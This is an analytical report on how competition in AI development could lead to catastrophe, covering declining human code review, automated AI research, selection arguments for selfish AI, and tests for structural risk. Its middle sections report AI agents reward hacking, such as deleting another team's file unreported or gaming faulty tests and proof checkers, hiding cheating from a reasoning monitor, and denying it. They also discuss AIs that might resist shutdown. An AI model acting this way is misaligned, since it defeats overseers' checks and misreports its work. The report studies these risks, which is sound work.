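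That is a fair criticism of the stories, and of any forecast that extends today's trends in a straight line, but it weakens the argument about competition less. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, including taxes on AI revenue and laws that keep people in charge of important decisions. They worry that a country that adopted such measures alone would lose some of its wealth and power to countries that didn't. Resistance isn't necessarily reassuring, either. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself set off major social conflict, perhaps before such AI exists.

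### Adoption so far

More than 70 per cent of developers said in 2026 that they used AI every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). It is less clear how much AI helps them. In controlled experiments, developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI, but in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down by 19 per cent.

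Companies can use AI heavily without cutting jobs. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes written by AI rose from almost none to about 90 per cent, while the number of developers who reviewed code grew by half. One growing company is weak evidence about the wider labour market. But when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025, labour's share of US output had stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century, so AI had not begun to replace human work in general. Losses in a few occupations would barely change that national figure.

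Sceptics can reasonably say that change is slow even where managers push for it. The software company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, yet output took ten months to double, and AI made little difference to work on its older code.

Slow adoption gives people more time to notice problems and respond. But its pace doesn't show where it will stop, and Kulveit and colleagues designed their argument for a world in which AI improves gradually. Slow adoption is a stronger objection to Critch's fastest story, in which automated organizations do business with almost every major company within 150 days.

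### More code than people can read

Software companies are the best place to look for the next step because they adopted AI early and record who checked what. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the medium-sized company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

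| | Before or early in the change | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People reviewed more changes than before, but the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month and approved the rest without comment.

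He and his colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes. This is good news for the company, but these measures would miss a fault nobody had noticed yet, and they can't show whether the engineers still understood their own product.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent on other changes.

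Those falls are about what one would expect if reviewers wrote as many comments as before but spread them over almost three times as much code. The share of changes that received some human review held steady at about 80 per cent where there was no sign of AI use, but fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes.

AI can help review code as well as write it, so the shortage of human attention may not matter if AI systems check each other's work well enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) offers limited support for this. Nearly all the developers it covers had some experience of AI review, and 79 per cent had used AI to help them understand a code change. But the results don't suggest that AI review solves the problem of keeping up, and interviews indicate that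 developers often turned to it because they already had too much to review.

Software may also be an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can test whether code works. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers or draft its contracts may not discover a mistake for years.

It is harder to say how much of this was caused by rivals. He and colleagues mention that Shopify, an online shopping company, made using AI effectively a basic expectation of its staff, and that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase fired engineers who wouldn't adopt it. In both cases managers put pressure on employees, perhaps because they feared competitors, but perhaps just because they wanted more work for the same wages.

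### Handing AI research to AI

The companies that build AI have automated more of their work than most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. Leading meant completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the results. A person can do all of that without understanding how the results work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

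Hendrycks and colleagues explain why automating AI research could matter more than any other kind of automation. If a company had an AI system that could do world-class AI research, it could run 10,000 copies of the system at 100 times human speed. They suggest that the company might make decades of progress in a few months. Each improvement could also make the AI better at research, so the next improvement would come sooner.

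Bodkin and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI has already been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it is increasingly able to build its own successors. His remark isn't a measurement, and progress on the scale Hendrycks and colleagues imagine may be hard to reach. Thousands of AI researchers would still have to share computers to run their experiments, so progress might not rise in proportion to their number. But even doubling the pace would halve the time safety researchers and regulators have to prepare for a given level of capability.

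Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down so that its staff can understand what they are building. If one company slows down and its rival doesn't, the rival may build the next model first. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies might weaken checks on human understanding for this reason, but add that the heads of these companies have their own good reasons not to lose track of the work. A company with no rivals would probably automate its research too, because faster research is valuable in itself, but it could more easily pause when its staff stopped understanding the work.

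Outsiders can't easily tell how well the staff are keeping up. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how often people step in to correct AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures don't show whether the person understood the code or only saw that the result was wrong. They found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what AI has produced.

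### Whether people could take the work back

If people kept their skills, they could take the work back after something went wrong. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who used AI understood the tools less well, were worse at reading code and finding bugs, and were not significantly faster on average.

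This is evidence that people learn less when AI does part of the work, at least in the short run. It doesn't show that a profession would lose knowledge it already has. He and colleagues cite another experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. People have also given up many skills without regretting it. Few drivers could repair a modern engine, for example, but mechanics can. The danger in the stories is that no specialists would be left who still had the skills.

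Institutions can fall behind even when individuals don't. US bank regulators expect banks to document and check the mathematical models they rely on. When they revised their guidance in 2026, regulators left out generative AI and AI agents because these were new and changing quickly. Their caution about writing rules too early is understandable, but it leaves a gap in one of the most mature systems for checking automated decisions.

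No one has yet shown that a large company or government couldn't go back to having people do the work. An engineering team that has stopped reading its code could start again, though it would work more slowly for a while. Going back would be much harder if the company's suppliers, bank and competitors had also stopped reading their code.

| Step on the path | What people have observed | What remains a prediction |
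| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies hand work to AI | Widespread use in software, including at the companies that build AI | AI does most paid work |
| Rivals have to follow | Managers demand that staff use AI | Companies that hold back go out of business |
| People check less | Human reviewers see a smaller share of code | People can't oversee the economy even if they try |
| Skills and institutions fade | Weaker learning in short experiments, gaps in some rules | Nobody knows how to do essential work without AI |
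| Going back costs too much | No clear case | People can't withdraw without losing food, power or other necessities |
| Institutions stop serving people | Oil states, as a rough comparison | Companies and governments no longer need human workers, customers or taxpayers |

The observed rows don't prove the others, since a company can automate its code review without starting a process that ends with the loss of the world's farmland. The observations make the path more credible mainly because they show what companies do when checking everything would slow them down. At the company He and colleagues studied, for example, managers sent work around the human reviewers.

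### What it costs to stay in charge

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep control of their AI systems. A firm that doesn't understand its own software may lose customers after a breakdown, and a bank that can't explain its trades may lose a lot of money. Looking after people might also cost very little if AI made the economy enormously productive. In that case, a company or country that put people first wouldn't fall far behind one that didn't.

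Whether this is right depends on how human control affects growth. Imagine two companies that start at the same size. One reinvests all its returns and grows by a factor of *G*. The other spends a share *t* of its returns on keeping people safe and in charge, which lowers its growth rate by the same proportion. Over the same period it grows by a factor of

*G*^(1 − *t*).

If *G* is 10,000 and *t* is 5 per cent, the second company grows about 6,300-fold and ends up 63 per cent as large as its rival, which is far from being driven out of business. But if waiting for human decisions halves its growth rate, it grows only 100-fold and ends up at 1 per cent of its rival's size.

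Companies can therefore keep humans in control if this adds only a small cost, but it is very hard to sustain if it limits how fast they can operate. Feeding and housing people seems to add only a small cost. Having them read everything seems more likely to limit speed, and evidence from software suggests that companies are already running into that limit. They might avoid this by having people check only the most important decisions, if someone can tell in advance which ones those are.

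Kulveit and colleagues argue that controlling AI inside each company might not be enough, because society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company that replaced its staff with AI would be following its owners' instructions perfectly, but it would also slightly reduce the income that gives people influence over the economy. No single company would have much reason to consider that loss. It is unclear from the stories whether this makes the path separate from misalignment, because both stories also end with AI systems whose aims people never chose.

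### When lost jobs become a catastrophe

Unemployment alone is not a catastrophe, if that means harm on the scale of a million deaths. Rich countries have been through deep recessions without harm on that scale, and people who lost their jobs to AI might live well if governments shared out the gains. Grey and Segerie still list mass unemployment as an example of catastrophic risk, because it could destabilize entire economies and lead to political upheaval. Most of the harm would then come from the upheaval, so an assessor would need to estimate how likely job losses are to cause it.

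Kulveit and colleagues consider even the mild outcome they describe an existential catastrophe because, although people might be richer and healthier than they are today, humanity would have permanently lost the ability to choose its own future. An assessment that counts only deaths would give this outcome a score of zero. Chin's definition, which includes severe disruption of the global political order, might cover it. Whoever draws up the assessment has to decide whether losing control is a harm in itself, because evidence about jobs or code review can't settle that question.

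The severe outcome would count as catastrophic by any threshold. It is also the least certain part of the path, because it requires governments to do nothing, or be unable to help, while their citizens lose access to food or water.

### Convenience without competition

People might gradually come to depend on AI even if nobody were racing. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people may hand more and more functions to AI "out of convenience", and their story opens with somebody who would rather not write an email. A lonely person can also turn to a patient AI companion without any pressure from competitors.

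Kulveit and colleagues name several reasons for companies to adopt AI, most of which would also apply to a monopoly. AI can work all night, and a company can copy it as often as it likes. Human workers also come with payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. Once workers expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

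Competition would still affect how fast this happened and how easily it could stop. A monopoly that noticed its staff losing track of their work could slow down and accept a lower profit, but a company with aggressive rivals might lose its customers if it did the same. Critch's stories depend on this pressure at almost every step, including the one in which countries relax their rules to attract business.

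The race therefore adds only part of the risk of the corporate path, and nobody has measured how much. Researchers could start by comparing companies in crowded markets with public agencies and protected monopolies that have access to the same AI tools. If the agencies and monopolies hand over decisions and stop checking them just as quickly, the main cause is probably convenience rather than competition.

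## Checking whether competition favours AI systems that harm people

In the story of the autonomous economy, AI systems become selfish partly because companies keep copying whichever ones perform best. Hendrycks and colleagues took this idea from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), published three months earlier. The paper argues that competition among companies and among armed forces works like natural selection, and that the AI systems it favours will tend to gain influence at people's expense.

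Behaviour is "selfish" here if it helps something spread at the expense of others, even if it doesn't intend to. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would spread more slowly and so die out, whether or not the lions understood why.

Suppose two companies sell AI agents that prepare tax returns. One agent never breaks the law, and the other breaks it whenever it is unlikely to get caught. The second agent's developer may have asked it only to make tax bills as low as possible. Its clients pay less tax, so it wins more business and other companies imitate it. Hendrycks argues more generally that an agent with weaker rules has more options and will therefore tend to outperform one with stronger rules.

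He expects competition to favour several other traits, such as only appearing to be useful or being hard to switch off. If a company can remove one AI system in an afternoon but needs another to run its payroll, it is more likely to keep the second when it next makes cuts.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes or living things.

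| Condition | Among gazelles | Among AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation | Some run faster than others | Models differ in skill, honesty and willingness to break rules |
| Inheritance (Hendrycks calls it retention) | Fast parents tend to have fast young | Developers reuse code, data and training methods, and imitate rivals |
| Different rates of spread | Lions catch fewer of the fast ones, which leave more young | Some models attract more users and more imitators |

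AI development meets all three conditions, but so do many harmless things, including Hendrycks's own examples of car designs and musical genres. He replies that a car design can't act by itself and a political party can't exist without people, whereas AI agents might one day act by themselves and exist without people. This distinction is fair, but it concerns how much damage a selfish system could do. The three conditions imply only that traits which help AI models spread will become more common, not that those traits will be harmful.

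Inheritance is also less strict in AI than in animals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow features from each other and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which animals can't do. They think this mixing weakens natural selection, although it could also help a harmful but profitable feature reach every company sooner.

### How quickly a small advantage grows

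Suppose two kinds of AI system start with equal shares of the market, and one spreads 10 per cent faster in each generation. After *n* generations, its share is

1.1^*n* / (1 + 1.1^*n*).

The faster kind makes up 52 per cent of the total after one generation, 72 per cent after 10 and 99 per cent after 50. Even if it started as one system in a million, it would make up half after about 145 generations.

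How long this takes depends on what counts as a generation. If each new model is a generation and one comes out every six months, 50 generations take 25 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice. But Hendrycks imagines AI systems that design their own successors and produce several generations in minutes.

The same calculation applies if the faster kind is honest. It assumes that nobody intervenes. Suppose the faster kind is harmful, and developers find and withdraw a fraction *p* of its copies in each generation. Its advantage then falls from 1.1 to 1.1 × (1 − *p*), which is below 1 if *p* is more than about 9 per cent. If developers catch 20 per cent, the harmful kind has almost disappeared after 50 generations, but if they catch only 5 per cent, it still reaches a share of 90 per cent. Modest inspection can therefore reverse the result, as long as the harmful systems don't get better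 at passing it.

### How much current models differ

There is good evidence that AI agents vary in one relevant trait, reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks.

The test uses 25 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

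OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Two other Google models fell between them, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 per cent, so cheating rates can differ greatly between models from the same company.

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are very successful, which counts against the view that the market rewards cheating. But their customers may have chosen them for other reasons, and one set of results can't show whether cheating is becoming more or less common. A better test would follow many models for several years to see whether the ones that cheat more gain or lose users.

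Customers may also find it hard to tell which models cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up cheating from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its answer was wrong, so a correct program would always fail. Agents were told not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to satisfy the faulty test, instead of submitting a correct program that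 failed or reporting the fault.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost all of the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one still cheated.

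In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

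By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the test.

This is imitation, not market selection. The agents changed their behaviour because of what they had read, while the underlying models stayed the same. No customer dropped an honest model for a dishonest one, and no developer built a new model from the successful cheats.

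Cheating also passed poorly to later agents. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread within a team, but weak evidence that later agents inherit it.

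A shared library can make the habit last longer. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved claim trivially true without changing its text. The automatic checker accepted this, and the platform saved every accepted proof in a library where other agents would look for good techniques. Soon the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. This is closer to natural selection, because the library kept whatever passed the check and later work built on it, although it spread a method rather than a new kind of model.

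The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which cheating seems to have spread among agents through a message board. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some of them may have needed little encouragement to do it.

### Breeders instead of nature

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, but breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI now does much of the work of building new AI, but people still decide which models to release and which to retire.

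Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad one, which includes deliberate breeding, to argue that AI systems are subject to natural selection. He then predicts that they will be selfish based on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which organisms reproduce.

Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* uses Tierra as its example of unguided selection. Tierra was a digital world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites and deception evolved there without anyone designing them. Selection is guided in the newer Darwin Gödel Machine, where a language model rewrites coding agents, and those that do well on programming tests chosen by people produce more versions.

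Competition can also make a product safer if buyers demand safety. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry sees similar pressure on AI companies, which retrain models that deceive people.

Boudry and Friederich admit that breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

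### Breeders have to sell what they breed

Hendrycks answered much of this objection in advance, in an appendix to his paper. Competition limits what developers can select for, even if they resemble breeders. If one company selects for caution while its rivals select for results, it may lose its customers to them. He writes that what developers select for is mostly "a function of competition" rather than of what would make AI safest.

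This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human control is enough to make AI safe. It doesn't establish that AI will become selfish, because buyers may prefer obedient systems. An office manager has no use for an assistant that ignores instructions. The tax agent is a harder case, since its clients benefit from its dishonesty and everybody else pays for it. Competition is most likely to favour harmful systems when buyers can't see the harm or don't suffer it.

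Breeders can also be wrong about what they are selecting for. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to detect cheating in a model's written reasoning. When they tried to make models honest by also rewarding them for satisfying the monitor, heavily trained models kept cheating but stopped writing down that they meant to. This weakens an argument by Boudry and Friederich, who suspect that stories of AI deceiving its breeders are circular, since an AI would have to be selfish already to want to deceive them. A model may learn to hide its cheating simply because hidden cheating scores well. However, a company with no rivals could make the same mistake.

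In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They think AI is moving towards the second. Boudry quotes several of their objections to the comparison with farm animals. One is that farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't make the cows harder to control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which might make it harder to control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to control an agent that can write software and spend money.

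Müller and his colleagues also point out that developers aren't the only people who select AI systems. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users might then favour versions that get past filters or keep people hooked. Boudry answers that many people selecting for different traits are less likely to converge on one selfish type, just as dog owners have produced both poodles and rottweilers. He adds that any harm would come from what people wanted rather than from blind evolution. That may be right, but if most of them want profit, their choices could still produce harmful systems.

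Both sides agree that natural selection could make AI systems dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. Attempts to destroy them might make matters worse by leaving the most resistant systems to spread, as antibiotics can with bacteria. Boudry expects some AI systems to escape control like this eventually, but he doubts that the result would be a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a threat of irreversible damage. Their argument is a reason for precautions, but not evidence that such a threat is close. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need measurable signs of when an AI system had become capable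 of evolving.

### Why this is a route to rogue AI

If Hendrycks is right, competition will produce AI systems that deceive their owners, gather power and resist being switched off. Those are misaligned systems, and once people can no longer control them they are rogue AI. The race would explain why there were so many of them, but the systems themselves would be the direct cause of any catastrophe. This part of the race category is therefore a cause of rogue AI rather than a separate risk.

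The argument can still change the estimate for rogue AI. Hendrycks contrasts it with the more familiar worry that faulty training will give a powerful system the wrong goals. A careful company might fix its own training, but its rivals' systems could spread faster. The estimate should therefore cover all the AI systems that people are likely to use, not just the most careful company's models.

Some of what Hendrycks calls selfish isn't misalignment. His definition includes an AI system that puts people out of work, even if it does exactly what its owner wants. A weapon that people have bred to kill, and that kills on command, is also under its owner's control. The tax agent's fraud is misalignment if its owner told it to obey the law, but misuse if its owner told it not to get caught.

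Some of the rogue AI that selection might produce would arise even without a race. A monopoly that trained its models with faulty tests would also produce some that cheat, though it would have more time to find them before release.

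## Testing whether a race can cause catastrophe without misuse or misalignment

If competition favours deceptive AI systems, it adds to the risk of rogue AI, which most lists of catastrophic AI risks already include. Other paths from a race to catastrophe may not fit any existing category. Three tests help to find them.

- The no-fault test: suppose nobody intends harm and every AI system does what its operator wants. Does the path still reach catastrophe?
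- The no-rival test: take away the rivalry and leave everything else as it was. Does the path disappear?
- The single-change test: could changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls have prevented the harm?

The single-change test comes from Google DeepMind's definition of structural risks. Shah and colleagues define them as harms that arise between several people, organizations or AI systems, and that no single change of that kind would have prevented.

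A path that fails the no-fault test needs an attacker or a faulty machine, so an assessment probably covers it already. A path that would still lead to catastrophe without the rivalry may be a grave risk, but the race did not create it. If a single change would have been enough to prevent the catastrophe, it is better to start with whoever could have made that change than with a treaty. A catastrophe caused entirely by the race would therefore need no attacker or faulty machine, would not happen without the rivalry, and could not be prevented by a single change.

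| Case | Still a catastrophe with no ill intent and obedient AI? | Gone without the rivalry? | Could one change have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation from a false alarm | Yes, unless the AI itself made the error | Mostly | Yes for any one war, but the overall risk would hardly fall |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes for the loss of influence, doubtful for mass deaths | No, but slower | No |
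| Attack on a rival's AI project | Yes, though the attacker intends limited damage | Almost entirely | Yes for any one attack, but the motive would remain |
| Rushed release of a misaligned model | No | No, but less likely | Yes |

The answers are not clearly yes, yes and no for any of the four cases. The attack on a rival's AI project comes closest, followed by the false alarm. Gradual loss of influence is the most clearly structural case, but competition is only part of its cause. The rushed release is an ordinary case of misalignment that a race makes more likely.

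### A false alarm

Automated defences on two sides could turn a false alarm into a war within minutes. If an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile attack, it hasn't done what its operator wanted, so this path to war fails the no-fault test. But the error may lie outside the AI. In 1983 the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and reported a missile attack that wasn't happening. An AI system instructed to fire on such a warning would have followed its instructions correctly by firing.

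A war could even start without any error. Suppose a patrol drone flies close to a warship, and the ship's defences jam the drone's signals, as the navy instructed. The drone's side has told its systems to treat jamming as an attack, so they fire on the ship. Both sets of machines have followed their instructions, and neither government wanted a battle. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the general point that AI agents can each be aligned and still cause harm together.

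So far, the idea that a race can cause catastrophe without misuse or misalignment is mostly theory. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can use, says that structural risks from agents have mostly not materialized. By contrast, agents making ordinary mistakes have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

The no-rival test is too easy to pass if it removes all hostility between two countries, because neither would then point weapons at the other and almost any war between them would disappear. A fairer version leaves the hostility in place and removes only the pressure to automate faster than either side would choose alone. More alarms would then reach a person with time to doubt them. Some danger would remain, since the 1983 alarm happened without any AI race.

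*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a similar test, leaving out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with only one AI system. But a risk can require several AI systems without requiring rivalry. Two power companies that cooperate closely could still black out a region if their AI systems reacted badly to each other.

The single-change test gives different answers for one war and for the risk of war. After any particular war, investigators could probably name a change that would have prevented it, such as making one system wait for a second sensor. Suppose, however, that the two sides have 20 automated systems between them, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of starting a war by itself. The yearly risk is

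1 − 0.99^20,

or about 18.2 per cent. Making one of the systems perfectly safe lowers it only to 17.4 per cent. Google DeepMind's wording, which asks what would have prevented the harm, points to the first answer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask instead whether changing one actor's behaviour would alter the level of risk, which points to the second. An assessor is trying to estimate future risk, so their version is more useful here.

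### Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose influence even if every AI system served its owner faithfully, because once the economy no longer needs workers, those who run it have less reason to serve them. This part of the corporate path passes the no-fault test fairly easily, but it is less clear that the part in which people die does.

The best-known version of that ending is Critch's story of the "Production Web". *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells it with more detail about the automated companies' goals. The AI systems learn these goals by imitating human business leaders, and pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. At first this is roughly what the owners want, but it no longer is once the companies begin ruining farmland.

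If the systems were obedient, a board that saw this happening could order its company to stop. But its competitors might carry on, in which case the company would lose its business and save very little land. Mass deaths are still possible with obedient AI, but only if the owners together fail to stop something that threatens them too. That has happened with slower and less deadly kinds of pollution, but it is much less certain that owners would keep going until food and water ran out.

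In Critch and Russell's story, competition pushes companies to automate their own work and to prefer trading with other automated companies, which are faster to deal with. That preference eventually leads them to trade in a closed loop, leaving them with no commercial reason to protect people. Without rivals, a company would have less reason to hurry its suppliers, but it might still automate for convenience, so removing competition would probably slow this process without ruling it out.

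No single change would prevent the outcome. If one company kept its workers, or one AI system became more considerate, the rest of the economy would continue much as before.

### An attack on a rival's AI project

A state might also start a war to stop a rival from winning the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two reasons it might do so. The rival could lose control of a very powerful AI system, which would endanger everyone, or it could keep control and use the system to dominate other countries. A government that fears both has reason to attack whether or not it expects the rival's safety work to succeed.

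The state could escalate in steps, starting by spying on its rival to find out what it is building. Agents or hackers could then secretly spoil the training data or damage the model so that it performs badly, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that failed, the state could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. The next step would be missile strikes on the data centre, and the last would be threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI.

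Hendrycks and colleagues present this mainly as a way to keep the peace, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If every government knows that a bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, none may try, and the standoff could delay superintelligence. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Catastrophe could follow if this deterrence fails. For example, a government might misread sabotage as the start of a larger attack and retaliate against the saboteur's power grid or armed forces.

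*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that the standoff is stable only if states can see each other's AI projects clearly and have a good chance of sabotaging them. Both conditions probably hold while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. A government that expected to lose sight of its rival's project might strike early. Moving data centres deep underground could also tempt a rival to strike early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual, so a rival would have years to attack before the data centres were protected.

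This path passes the no-fault test, even though the attacker intends some harm. A government that bombs a data centre wants to destroy computers, not to start a war that kills millions. The AI system inside may be working perfectly or may not exist yet. Using AI to break into the rival's network would count as misuse, but firing a missile or bribing an engineer would not.

Better alignment might not make a race safer. It would reduce a country's fear that its rival will lose control of its AI, but it would also make that AI more useful for dominating other countries. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which progress on alignment makes AI easier for people to misuse. In a race, the added danger could arise before anyone misuses AI, because a country that fears being dominated might attack its rival first.

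Without the race, most of the motive for an attack would disappear. Some would remain even if one country developed superintelligence slowly and for its own reasons, because its neighbours might still fear the result. Governments have seriously considered preventive attacks without always carrying them out. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, despite the intense rivalry.

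These cases also show the difficulty with the single-change test. If the test is taken literally, very few wars would count as structural, because a leader can prevent an attack by refusing to order it. But the refusal leaves the rival's project and the fear of it in place, and the next leader may decide differently.

### A rushed release

Suppose a company releases a misaligned model early to beat a competitor, and people lose control of it. The no-fault test excludes this case because the test's premise is that the model does what its operator wants. The single-change test also excludes it, since aligning that one system would have prevented the disaster.

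The rivalry still affects how much risk people will accept. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a future AI race with the first atomic bomb test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of that, and calculations put the real risk lower. The paper warns that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of catastrophe above one in ten.

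They point out that Germany, the rival the bomb's makers had feared, had already surrendered by then. The example is therefore a rough test of how people act without a rival, and it suggests that they can hold to higher standards once a race is over. It is weak evidence, though, because the calculations were reassuring and nobody had to choose between keeping to the limit and going ahead with the bomb. Even a company without competitors could release a misaligned model, out of overconfidence or for the revenue.

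*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) had already classed races as a contributing factor. Its first tier of risks contains the ways in which people might deploy an AI system that humanity could neither stop nor survive. Its second tier contains social conditions that make such a deployment more likely, including "unsafe development races".

They explain that developers hurried by a race would be more likely to overlook how powerful a system was, or that it was misaligned. They would also have less time to secure it against theft or accidental release. A military group that was losing might even deploy a dangerous system on purpose. In each case, the last step before the disaster is something other than the race. *Misalignment or misuse?* likewise says that races increase all kinds of risk.

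### Calling the war a mistake

The most serious objection to these results is that they depend on definitions. Google DeepMind's paper has two definitions of structural risk, under which the false alarm is classified differently. The short definition, used for the single-change test, doesn't limit how quickly the harm arrives. The longer one also requires the cause to develop slowly enough for people to have plenty of time to counteract it. If a system does harm through a short series of actions without knowing that they will be harmful, Shah and colleagues call it a mistake.

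Under the longer account, a war that lasts ten minutes counts as a mistake rather than a structural catastrophe. But the armed forces may have spent the previous ten years removing people from the decision to retaliate, which would have given everyone plenty of time to object. Whether the war counts as structural therefore depends on whether its duration is measured from the alarm or from the first order for an automated defence.

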